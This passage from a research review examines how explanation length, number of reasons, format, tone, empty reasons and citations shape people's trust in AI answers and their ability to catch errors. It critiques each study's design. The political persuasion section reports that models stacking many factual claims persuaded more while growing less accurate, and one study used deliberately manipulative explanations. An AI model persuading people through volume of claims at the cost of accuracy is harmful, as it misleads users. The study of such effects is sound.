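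Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made participants rely less on what they knew. Seeing the personality score raised accuracy by 18.2 points among people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 among those who saw one reason and 15.0 among those who saw three. Part of this difference may come from the first half of the experiment, when reasoning made people slightly more accurate and so left them less room to improve. The higher agreement in the second half is better evidence for their conclusion. But the published agreement rates combine right and wrong recommendations, so they can't show whether people became worse at telling the two apart.

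### Length and expressed confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations while keeping the question and the AI's answer the same. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the main experiment on length, 179 people each saw 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was right.

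Every answer came in nine versions, combining three lengths with three levels of confidence ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure"). The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest versions had about nine words and gave the answer and the statement of confidence but no reasons.

Long explanations made people more confident than short ones did, and short explanations made them more confident than no reasons did. The evidence for both differences was strong. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a difference with how well they fit no difference, was 25 for long against short explanations and more than 100 for short explanations against no reasons.

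Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them spot errors. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would produce 0.5. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for versions with no reasons, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one.

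These participants had little chance of checking the content. When they answered the multiple-choice questions with the AI's help, they did about as well as the AI alone (51% against 52% with GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% with PaLM 2). When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of the same questions. They also earned a flat fee, which gave them little incentive to study a long explanation. Someone who knew the subject might have benefited more from a longer explanation. People who rated their own knowledge highly did not do detectably better, but self-ratings are a poor test of expertise.

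The AUC figures were low partly because of the design. In the nine-version experiment, the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence, so taking "I am sure" seriously did not help participants judge whether an answer was right. In a separate experiment with ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence, which users don't normally see, separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78.

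#### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Each step in wording from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure" raised people's confidence, with a Bayes factor above 100 in every set of questions. To simulate a chatbot that expresses doubt when its internal confidence is low, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people distinguished right from wrong answers better than people who had seen ordinary explanations, an improvement that longer explanations had not produced.

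However, the participants' own answers did not become more accurate. People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. The researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence using the same data, though they found that the exact values mattered little. Nobody used a chatbot that worked this way.

### Where the effect levels off

Maehigashi and Yamada (2025), in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, looked for the explanation length beyond which more text no longer increases acceptance. People chose a travel route with advice from an AI that explained its recommendations in Japanese. Explanations of 100 and 300 characters both raised trust and acceptance compared with no explanation, and their effects did not differ significantly. A further experiment used explanations of 50, 100, 300 and 1,000 characters. People accepted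 more recommendations with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance did not differ significantly among 100, 300 and 1,000. Trust ratings did not change with length.

Maehigashi and Yamada put the threshold at 100 characters, which they equate to about 50 English words. This estimate is rough, because the explanations that outperformed the 50-character ones were 300 and 1,000 characters long. The levelling-off could come anywhere between 50 and 300 characters.

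A threshold near this length would fit the other experiments. In Chen and colleagues' study, a single reason of about 60 words produced nearly all of the increase in agreement. Steyvers and colleagues' short explanations were under 50 words and their long ones were over 50, so confidence could still rise between the two. However, the three studies used different tasks (hiring decisions, exam questions and travel routes) and measured different outcomes.

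Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues (2024), in *Why should I trust you?*, found that lengthening an explanation had an effect well beyond 50 words. In one experiment, 249 people used a fictional health website that recommended a wellness plan and explained the choice in either 55 or 120 words. In another, 235 people used a fictional car insurance website with explanations of 53 or 398 words. The short texts listed the factors behind the recommendation, and the long ones also described how the system had weighed them. In both experiments, people who read the longer text felt that they understood the system better and felt more assured about it, although the researchers had expected the detail to overload them.

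On the insurance website, the average rating for understanding rose from 3.62 to 3.88, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations, when the explanation appeared automatically. When people had to click a button to read it, the ratings were 3.64 for the short text and 3.59 for the long one, though some people may never have clicked.

A person's sense of understanding a system is different from their acceptance of its advice, so one could keep growing after the other has levelled off. The longer texts also contained real information about the calculation, so readers had good reason to feel better informed. But the websites were fictional and the recommendations had no right answer, so the ratings can't show whether anyone's understanding improved.

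### Length and error detection

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested whether an explanation's length affects how well people catch mistakes. They showed 24 professionals 15 of GPT-5's answers to questions from a modified Watson–Glaser test, which some employers use to assess applicants' critical thinking. Seven of the answers were wrong because the researchers had changed the final conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so readers could catch an error just by noticing that the conclusion didn't follow from the reasoning.

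The explanations ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into thirds by length. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the accuracy that their statistical model estimated, and d' from those rates.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 75.5% | −0.12 |
| Medium | 81.1% | 45.8% | 0.99 |
| Long | 79.5% | 69.3% | 0.32 |

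Medium-length explanations look far better, as Friedman and colleagues had predicted. But there were only seven wrong answers, so each of the three lengths had just two or three. A single glaring contradiction among the medium ones could account for much of their advantage. GPT-5 also wrote explanations of different lengths for different questions, so the advantage could partly reflect the questions rather than the length. The statistical model accounts for question difficulty, but two or three questions per length are too few to separate difficulty from length.

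People accepted about seven in ten or more of the wrong answers, whether the explanation was short or long, even though finding the errors took no specialist knowledge.

### Factual claims in political persuasion

The largest body of evidence on the amount of content comes from political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models tried to change the views of 76,977 participants in conversations covering 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far attitudes moved and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

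Conversations that contained more factual claims tended to persuade more. The most effective instruction given to the models was to supply as much information as possible, which made them up to 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade did. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

These results don't isolate the effect of the number of claims. The researchers assigned instructions at random, and an instruction to give more information can also change a conversation's tone, its length and the kind of evidence the model uses.

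A persuasive conversation resembles a post-hoc explanation in that the model starts from a fixed conclusion, but the differences are large. A person in a conversation can object, and the model can aim its next claim at the objection, whereas a reader of an explanation gets the same list of reasons whatever they think. The outcome of a persuasive conversation is also a shift in attitude, often on a question with no correct answer, so it can't be scored as accepting a right or wrong answer. The political results make it plausible that extra claims persuade regardless of quality, but they don't show how often extra reasons would lead someone to accept a wrong answer to an exam question.

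### Fewer causes and weaker reasons

People sometimes prefer explanations with fewer causes, according to psychological research reviewed in *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024). In Tania Lombrozo's experiments about invented alien diseases, people generally favoured these simpler explanations, though they chose a more complex one when they learned that it was more probable. Jeffrey Zemla and others found that ratings of everyday explanations, from sources such as Reddit, instead rose with both length and the number of causal mechanisms. Other work suggests that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains.

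Part of the disagreement may come from treating causes and reasons as the same thing. If an explanation requires three independent causes, each with a 90% chance of having occurred, the chance that all three occurred is 73%. Every added cause makes the explanation less likely to be true. But an independent reason to believe a conclusion makes it more likely, as when a doctor finds a second sign of an illness. It can therefore be sensible to prefer explanations with few causes and many reasons.

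Blom and colleagues tested AI explanations at several levels of complexity with 123 crowdworkers and five industry experts. The explanations came from a rule-based system that might, for example, conclude that a ship was fishing illegally. People generally preferred the more complex versions, but they did not want the low-level logical steps and rated explanations lower when they included common knowledge. Everything in the explanations had played a part in the system's reasoning, so readers gave relevant material lower ratings because they found it unnecessary.

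Adding weak reasons can also make strong ones less persuasive. In *The Dilution Effect* (1981), Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley found that people made less extreme predictions from useful information when irrelevant details came with it. Similarly, Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) found that people judged a drug's side effects as less severe overall when an advertisement listed minor side effects alongside serious ones than when it listed only the serious ones.

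One explanation is that people average the strengths of the reasons when they should add them. Suppose a reader scores two reasons at 9 out of 10 and a third at 3. The third reason raises the total from 18 to 21 but lowers the average from 9 to 7. A reader who averages will find the answer less convincing with the third reason, even though a weak but true reason doesn't weaken the other two.

In Petty and Cacioppo's experiment, nine weak arguments did worse than three. Their definition of "weak" offers a simpler explanation than averaging does. If each weak argument produces mostly unfavourable thoughts, each one subtracts from the total, so nine lower it more than three. Averaging can't explain the result, because nine equally weak arguments have the same average as three.

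Suspicion can also limit how many claims are persuasive. *When Three Charms but Four Alarms* (Shu and Carlson, 2014) found that three positive claims worked best in advertising when people knew that the source wanted to persuade them, and that a fourth made them sceptical. Readers who see a chatbot as a neutral adviser may be slower to become suspicious.

Dilution might partly explain why Chen and colleagues' three-reason texts did no better than the single reason. The extra reasons could have impressed some readers and weakened the case for others, leaving the average almost unchanged. Nobody rated the reasons one at a time, so the published results can't confirm this.

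### Separating number, length and information

Explanations with more reasons are usually longer, and longer explanations usually contain more information. Chen and colleagues tripled the number of reasons and roughly tripled the length. Nizette and colleagues increased the number of facts and the number of words at the same time. The full traces in Palod and colleagues' experiment were longer than the summaries but also differed in many other ways.

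A cleaner experiment would give people explanations of exactly 150 words that support the same answer with one, three or five reasons. The reasons in each explanation would be either all sound or all unsound. If the question were whether the platypus lays eggs, the sound version could say that the platypus is a monotreme, that biologists have found its eggs in burrows and that its young have an egg tooth for breaking the shell. The unsound version could say that it descends from birds, that all venomous animals lay eggs and that no animal with a bill gives birth to live young. Raters would need a way to check these claims, such as a page of background facts, and the explanations should contain no citations, which may sway raters on their own.

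An experiment that varies the number of reasons while fixing total length still can't fully isolate the effect of number. Total length equals the number of reasons multiplied by their average length, so changing one of the three always changes at least one other. In a 150-word explanation, a single reason gets all 150 words, while five reasons get an average of 30 each. If five reasons did worse, raters might dislike long lists, or 30 words might be too few to make a case. Repeating the experiment at 300 words would help, because researchers could then compare five reasons of 30 words with five of 60, though total length would also differ.

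A study should also control for how much information an explanation contains. One version could state a single reason five times in different words, so that it looks like a list of five reasons but contains no more information than one. If raters found that version as persuasive as five distinct reasons, they would be responding to the list's appearance.

If raters use the number of reasons as a cue, adding reasons should raise acceptance by about the same amount whether the reasons are sound or unsound. If raters weigh what they read, adding sound reasons should raise acceptance and adding unsound ones should lower it, as happened with Petty and Cacioppo's involved students. A test would need about 1,400 judgements for each version to detect a rise in acceptance from 65% to 70%, and more if each person makes several.

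Petty and Cacioppo came closest to this design in 1984 by varying number and quality separately. But their nine arguments presumably took up more space than three, and their "weak" arguments weren't necessarily unsound. Among the AI experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied length while holding the answer fixed, but did not vary soundness. Spitzer and colleagues compared correct and incorrect explanations for correct advice, but did not vary the number of reasons. Chen and colleagues' experiment would need the smallest change. A version that explained the single reason in 180 words would show whether giving three reasons has any effect beyond that of giving one reason at the same length.

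## Reasoning traces, summaries, layout and tone

The form of an explanation is everything that can change while its claims stay the same. For example, a chatbot might explain that the platypus is a monotreme and that monotremes lay eggs. It can write this as a paragraph or as numbered steps, put it beside the answer or behind a button, and use a confident or a hesitant tone. These choices don't change how sound the reasoning is, but they can affect how easily a reader spots a mistake.

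An explanation's form is hard to change without also changing its content. A summary omits some of the full trace, and a model asked to plan before solving a problem will write different sentences from one asked to solve it directly. Most of the experiments below therefore change some content as well as form.

### Full traces and summaries

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, had 559 people use a chatbot to help solve ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a summary of the reasoning with each answer, and a third saw a full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right half the time.

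| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Appeal of the chatbot (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Neither kind of reasoning improved people's scores, though Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that both would. The cleanest comparison is between the summary and the answer alone, because GPT-5 supplied the answers in both groups. Those two groups had almost identical scores, but people who saw summaries trusted the AI about 0.3 standard deviations more.

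The lower score with full traces is harder to interpret. GPT-5's full traces aren't available, so the researchers used another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. The two models did equally well on the ten problems, but they may write differently, and only this group had to press a button to see the answer. Something other than the length of the traces may therefore have lowered the scores.

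People who saw full traces scored closer to the AI's own 5 out of 10, which could mean they followed it more often when it was wrong. When asked how they had used the chatbot, 35.3% of the full-trace group described taking its answers with little checking, compared with 27.5% of the summary group, though the gap could be due to chance. Scores would also have fallen if the full traces confused people and led them to reject right answers. The published results don't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so they don't show which explanation is correct.

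#### People's estimates of their own performance

All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. The group shown full traces overestimated its score the most, by 2.4 problems compared with 1.7 for the group shown only the answer, because it solved fewer problems.

Participants also rated their confidence after each problem, and no format helped them tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The area under the curve, where guessing gives 0.5, was between 0.56 and 0.59 in every group. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, was 0.29 with the answer alone, 0.30 with summaries and 0.34 with full traces. Lower is better, and someone who answered "50%" every time would have scored 0.25. Participants who said they had carefully monitored their thinking while using the AI overestimated themselves slightly more than others did.

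Fernandes and colleagues attribute the overestimation to processing fluency, the tendency to treat text that is easy to take in as a sign that one has understood it. On this account, a smooth chain of reasoning makes the exchange feel good, and people credit themselves with some of the AI's apparent competence. The evidence comes from a statistical model in which the format affects how appealing people find the chatbot, and appeal predicts how much they overestimate themselves. Trust no longer predicts overestimation once the model accounts for appeal.

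This is weak support for the account. The appeal scale measures how interesting and novel the chatbot seemed. The same questionnaire has a scale for clarity and ease of use, which is closer to fluency, but the statistical model leaves it out. The path through appeal also explains only about a fifth (roughly 0.14 of a problem) of the difference in overestimation between the full trace and the answer alone. People rated the chatbot after finishing the problems, so believing they had done well may have made them like it more. If fluent reasoning had inflated people's opinion of themselves, the groups that saw reasoning should also have given clearly higher estimates, but they didn't.

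### Traces that help models more than readers

A model's reasoning trace is part of how it reaches an answer, and people may not find it readable. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) measured how useful several kinds of trace were for training smaller models and compared this with people's ratings of the traces. The questions were about which events in a passage happened at the same time, such as where a man worked while he was also employed by a certain university.

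One hundred people, split into four groups of 25, each read five examples of one kind of text and gave ratings from 1 to 5. One group read full traces from DeepSeek R1, another read GPT-4o-mini's summaries of those traces, and a third read its post-hoc explanations of them. The fourth group read short traces that the researchers had assembled by rule, which named the type of question and then the relevant fact.

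| | Full trace | Summary | Post-hoc explanation | Rule-based trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The texts ranked in nearly the opposite order when used for training. For all but one of the models tested, training on full traces gave the most accurate answers, and training on the rule-based traces that people liked best gave the least accurate. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should treat training a model and explaining it to users as separate goals.

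The ratings don't measure how well each text helps someone catch a mistake, because participants never had to judge whether an answer was right. The rule-based traces were correct by construction and had only two short steps, so they may have been rated highly because their content was simple. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people found full traces the least helpful format for understanding the AI, but judged answers about as accurately with them as with any other format.

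### Steps, plans and buttons

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning. The researchers recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and gave each person three problems from one area: arithmetic, factual questions that combine several sources, or logic. Every problem came in all six formats, in random order.

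The plainest format was a direct answer, and the next plainest was ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In the "majority vote" format, the model solved the problem five times and showed a solution with the most common answer, along with the number of attempts that reached it. The other formats were a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller questions, and a general template applied to the problem.

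Each person worked on three problems. They answered questions about the structure of the reasoning in one, looked for errors in another and rated how far they would rely on the reasoning in the third. For the error task, the researchers took reasoning that led to the right answer and inserted one mistake in some versions. A false alarm means someone reported an error in a version that had none.

| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms | Planted errors located | Easy to understand (1 to 5) |
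|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
| Template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

The remaining 10% of participants had no favourite. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and smaller questions even though step-by-step reasoning serves them better. The evidence that step-by-step reasoning serves people better is stronger than the evidence that they prefer the other formats. People located nearly all the planted errors in step-by-step reasoning and little more than half of those in plans, which is a large gap even for a small study. But the plan was hardly more popular than step-by-step reasoning, with 13 people (26%) preferring it against 11 (22%). When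 asked which format was best for understanding the steps, 21 people chose step-by-step reasoning and 11 chose the plan.

The false alarm rates are too uncertain to rank the formats. In the error task, each person judged one problem per format, so each format received at most 50 judgements, split between versions with and without an error. The published rates of 7.7% and 20.8% fit 2 false alarms out of 26 and 5 out of 24. The figures for locating errors also depend on which mistakes the researchers planted. Four of the six formats had only six versions with errors, so one or two hard-to-spot mistakes could have lowered a format's score.

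Extra structure did make the organisation of the reasoning easier to see. People identified a point where the reasoning changed direction in 64% of responses to the template and 60% of those to the plan, compared with 45% for the majority vote. They agreed much less about which step mattered most for the answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.11 for the template and 0.26 for the plan, and no format scored above 0.37. Headings such as "plan" and "solution" show where the parts begin but not which part the answer depends on, which readers need to know to check the argument.

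#### When the reasoning appears

Layout also includes when and how people see the reasoning. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six factual questions, such as whether Miami is a city on the American West Coast. One group saw the reasoning together with the AI's answer, another saw it after a short delay, and a third had to press a button to see it.

The differences between the groups were not significant. Average trust in the answer was 3.92 out of 5 when the reasoning appeared at once, 3.91 after a delay and 4.03 behind a button. People accepted the AI's answer 89%, 95% and 88% of the time, respectively. However, each group had only 22 or 23 people, so the difference in trust between any two has a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The study could have missed an effect as large as the one it found for tone. Also, if most people in the button group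 pressed the button, they read the same text as everyone else.

### Certainty and persuasion

Sun and colleagues varied tone by ending the reasoning with a sentence that expressed certainty ("I feel very certain about how I think about this question") or one that expressed hesitation, or by adding neither. They also wrote a sound and a flawed version of the reasoning for each answer, and each participant saw all six combinations.

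| | Trust in the answer (1 to 5) | Answer accepted | Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 4.14 | 96% | 5.96 |
| No statement | 3.97 | 91% | 5.59 |
| Hesitant | 3.75 | 84% | 5.31 |
| Sound reasoning | 4.09 | 94% | 5.77 |
| Flawed reasoning | 3.81 | 86% | 5.47 |

Changing the closing sentence from hesitant to certain moved trust by 0.39 points, while replacing flawed reasoning with sound reasoning moved it by 0.28. The sentence's tone was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound, because the researchers had paired every tone with both kinds of reasoning. Some participants said statements of uncertainty helped them decide how far to trust the AI. Those statements could not have helped in this experiment, but they might if a model expressed doubt only when it was likely to be wrong, as in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation.

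This is also one of the few experiments that changed the reasoning while keeping the answer the same. In the published example, both versions give the correct answer, that Miami is not on the West Coast. The flawed version first places Miami in California, then on the Atlantic. People responded to flaws of this kind, but such flaws are easy to see because the text contradicts both itself and common knowledge. If the other answers were also correct, people who rejected an answer because of its flawed reasoning were wrong about the answer.

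The paper gives the averages for tone and for soundness separately, so it can't show whether a confident sentence made people overlook a flaw. It also claims that flawed reasoning lowered trust more than showing no reasoning would have, but every group saw reasoning.

#### Persuasive narratives

Marusich and colleagues varied the tone of whole explanations. GPT-4o predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned above a certain income, and explained each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length, and the most persuasive ones contained exaggerated and manipulative language. Each participant saw explanations in one style or saw only the predictions.

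People followed the AI more often when its predictions came with neutral explanations written in sentences than when they saw the predictions alone. More persuasive wording did not increase reliance further, and the extremely persuasive style seemed to bring it back down. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the conditions. The researchers had expected each increase in persuasiveness to make people follow the AI more and become less accurate as a result.

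In an exploratory analysis, people who saw only the AI's predictions followed right ones more often than wrong ones. People who also saw explanations relied on the AI more, but much of the increase came from following wrong predictions, so they were less selective. That would explain why relying more on an AI that was right about 70% of the time did not make them more accurate. People also took longer to decide after reading extremely persuasive explanations. Of those who saw either persuasive style, 23% were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% of those who saw neutral explanations or none, but this difference could be due to chance.

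Participants in the experiment learned after every decision whether they had been right, which may have weakened the effect of tone. Someone who has just seen a glowing argument turn out to be wrong has reason to discount the next one. Chatbot users seldom get such quick feedback.

### Faith in numbers

Numbers can make an explanation seem authoritative, much as a confident tone can. In *The Who in XAI*, a study first released in 2021, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues asked people with and without a background in AI about robots that explained their actions in different ways. One robot gave reasons in words, one only stated what it was doing, and one displayed the numbers it had assigned to its possible moves. Both groups trusted the numbers more than was warranted. People with a background in AI tended to assume that they could use the numbers to diagnose the robot's behaviour, even when they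 couldn't say what the numbers meant. People without that background tended to see the numbers as a sign of intelligence.

People don't always prefer explanations that include numbers. In Lim and colleagues' study, only the majority-vote format came with a score for how much the model's attempts agreed, and none of the 50 participants chose it as their favourite. Participants also said they would rely on it less than on step-by-step reasoning (3.37 against 4.04 out of 5). The reasoning also differed between these formats, so the score may not explain the result. A direct test would attach "probably", "about 80%" or "81.3%" to the same explanation, and would include wrong answers to see whether the extra precision made people accept more of them.

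### Contrastive and selective explanations

Contrastive and selective explanations are partly a matter of form and partly of content, because they change which claims the reader sees. A contrastive explanation gives reasons for one answer over another. One for the platypus might read, "Most mammals bear live young, but monotremes are an exception." A reader about to answer "no" would learn where their reasoning had gone wrong, which they wouldn't learn from the plain monotreme explanation.

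In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca and colleagues tested a system that predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. Afterwards, people who had seen these explanations made better decisions on their own than people who had seen explanations of only the AI's choice.

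A selective explanation includes only the parts of the model's reasoning that the reader is likely to consider relevant. Lai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Selective Explanations* (2023), found signs that this can reduce overreliance and improve people's opinion of the AI. They traced part of the benefit to asking participants what they thought was relevant. Fernandes and colleagues similarly suggest that a chatbot that shows reasoning traces should ask users for a tentative answer while it works out its own. They did not test this, and their full-trace condition, which included a button meant to encourage people to think first, had the lowest scores.

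### Why the findings conflict

Full traces lowered scores in one experiment but did not detectably lower them in another. Tone mattered to participants in Sun and colleagues' study but hardly mattered to those in Marusich and colleagues' study. Much of the disagreement is probably because participants had different tasks and could compare different things.

| Study | Task | Could people check the answer? | What each person saw |
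|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | Solve logic problems | Some could, by solving the problem | One format |
| Bhambri and colleagues | Rate the reasoning | The task didn't require it | One format |
| Lim and colleagues | Find planted errors | Yes, from the problem and the steps | Six formats |
| Sun and colleagues | Accept or reject factual answers | Often, from general knowledge | One layout, three tones |
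| Marusich and colleagues | Predict grades or incomes | No, only estimate the odds | One style |

#### Difficulty

Following an AI can lower people's scores more when they can solve some of the problems themselves. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw only the AI's answers outscored it by more than one problem out of ten, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes. Deferring to it more would have pulled their scores down towards its score of 5. Palod and colleagues' participants were close to guessing without an explanation, so seeing a full trace could not lower their scores much.

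Flaws in an explanation are more visible when the question is easy. Anyone who knows where Miami is can reject the claim that it is in California, however the explanation is laid out. When the task is to predict a student's grade, readers have no such fact to check the answer against. An explanation can list real features of the student, such as study time and absences, and still end in a wrong prediction, so a reader who checks every claim about the student may find nothing wrong.

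#### Reading load

Bhambri and colleagues' participants found full traces exhausting, rating their mental demand at 4.65 out of 5. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, the overall workload with full traces was 45.2 out of 100, hardly different from 43.9 with the answer alone. Reading and rating the trace was the whole task in Bhambri's study, whereas Fernandes's participants had to solve a hard logic problem either way and could skim or skip the trace. About a tenth of Fernandes's full-trace group described the trace as a burden, and some asked the chatbot to shorten it. A long trace may tire people who have to read it but affect people quite differently if they only notice how thorough it looks.

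The word "trace" also covers texts of very different lengths. Lim and colleagues' explanations averaged about four steps, so their success with step-by-step reasoning is evidence for short, orderly working. We can infer little from it about the long, meandering traces that reasoning models produce.

#### One version or several

Some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Christopher Hsee showed this in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries, one with more entries and the other in better condition. People who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. Among people who saw only one, those shown the dictionary in better condition offered more, because neither group could tell whether the number of entries was large or small.

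The same could apply to tone. Sun and colleagues' participants saw certain, hesitant and neutral statements within a few minutes, so a hesitant one would have stood out, whereas Marusich and colleagues' participants saw only one style and had no neutral version to compare it with. Sun and colleagues' design could also explain why they detected an effect of tone but not of layout. Each participant saw every tone, but layout varied between small groups, which made its effect harder to detect.

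Whether it is more realistic for a study to show raters one version of an answer or two side by side depends on which raters it is studying. Users normally see one version, so they can't compare it with the same answer in another format, although they may see the tone vary from one answer to the next. Annotators who compare two responses side by side can see the differences in form, so their preferences may depend on features that a user reading either response alone would barely notice.

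## Empty, irrelevant and unfaithful reasons

An explanation can raise ratings even if it doesn't support the answer. A chatbot that says the platypus lays eggs might add "because it is an egg-laying animal", which only repeats the answer, or cite a web page about something else. It might also give a sound argument that it didn't use to reach the answer, which would mislead readers who take the argument for the model's own reasoning.

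### Empty reasons

Psychologists call a reason that carries no information "placebic". The classic test is in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). In the best known of its three field experiments, a stranger asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. The stranger gave no reason, a real reason (being in a rush) or an empty one (having to make copies, which is true of anyone who wants a photocopier). The table shows how many people agreed.

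| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the familiar form of a request with a reason, and attend to the content only when the request demands some effort.

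The evidence for this is thin. The small-favour groups had about 15 people each, so the rise from 60% to 93% means that 14 people agreed instead of 9 (p = 0.08 on an exact test). The reason may also not have been quite empty, because listeners may assume that someone who gives a reason has a pressing need. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a statistics blog post, counted more than 1,500 citations of the experiment and found that recent papers still mentioned it without scepticism.

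*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985), a partial replication also mentioned in the post, reports four studies, three of them at copying machines. In the first, a stranger made a request of 82 people, giving them different kinds of reason. Fewer agreed when the reason was within the stranger's control (not wanting to wait) than when it wasn't (feeling ill). If people had responded only to the form of the request, the kind of reason would have made no difference.

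*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested empty explanations in a prototype app that recommended food. Thirty people used the app and saw either no explanation, an empty one or a real one. An empty explanation in such an app might say that it recommends a meal because its algorithm selected that meal. People reported similar levels of trust with empty and real explanations. But with about ten people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.3 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Real explanations could therefore have produced considerably more trust without the study showing it.

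The more lasting contribution may be the use of empty explanations for a comparison group. If people trust a system more with an explanation than without one, the cause could be the explanation's content or its mere presence, and an empty explanation separates the two. A trial with 37 adolescents on a mathematics website also included placebo explanations for its recommended exercises. The researchers urged others to do the same, because a placebo shows how much transparency people need.

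### Random citations

A citation gives readers evidence they can check, but it can affect trust even when nobody checks it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Each citation appeared as a number, and hovering over it revealed a web address.

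The researchers found relevant citations by entering the finished answer into a search engine. For random citations, they used web addresses found for earlier participants' questions. Even the relevant pages had therefore played no part in producing the answer, though they could still support it.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though by less than relevant ones. The test comparing zero, one and five citations treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, but each person gave ten of them, so the result is less certain than it looks.

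The lower trust in random citations is puzzling because participants rarely checked citations. They hovered over one for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%, and without hovering they couldn't tell a random citation from a relevant one. If the loss of trust came entirely from the checked answers, it would have to be about ten times as large there as it was on average. Alternatively, people who had found one bad link may have distrusted later answers, or the groups may have differed by chance.

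Participants also gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. The paper's abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when people checked, but checking may not have caused it. The researchers assigned the citations at random, whereas participants chose when to check them, and someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its source. Ding and colleagues expected this, since their theory treats trust as a willingness not to monitor someone. Some questions may also have produced answers that were both less convincing and more worth checking.

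A bad link may well reduce trust too. Answers with random citations that people had checked averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could be due to chance. This is consistent with checking removing the benefit of a random citation, but people chose which answers to check, and the answers without citations had nothing to check. A fair test would randomly select which answers appear with the cited page already open.

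The experiment shows that people give credit for evidence they haven't looked at, which is reasonable only if the citations are usually relevant. We can't tell from it whether citations led people to believe more wrong answers, because participants asked whatever they liked and the researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct.

### Poor and plausible reasons for health claims

An irrelevant sentence is harder to overlook than a random web address. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked 300 people to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). A simulated AI fact-checker then gave a verdict on each statement, and people rated the statement again. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

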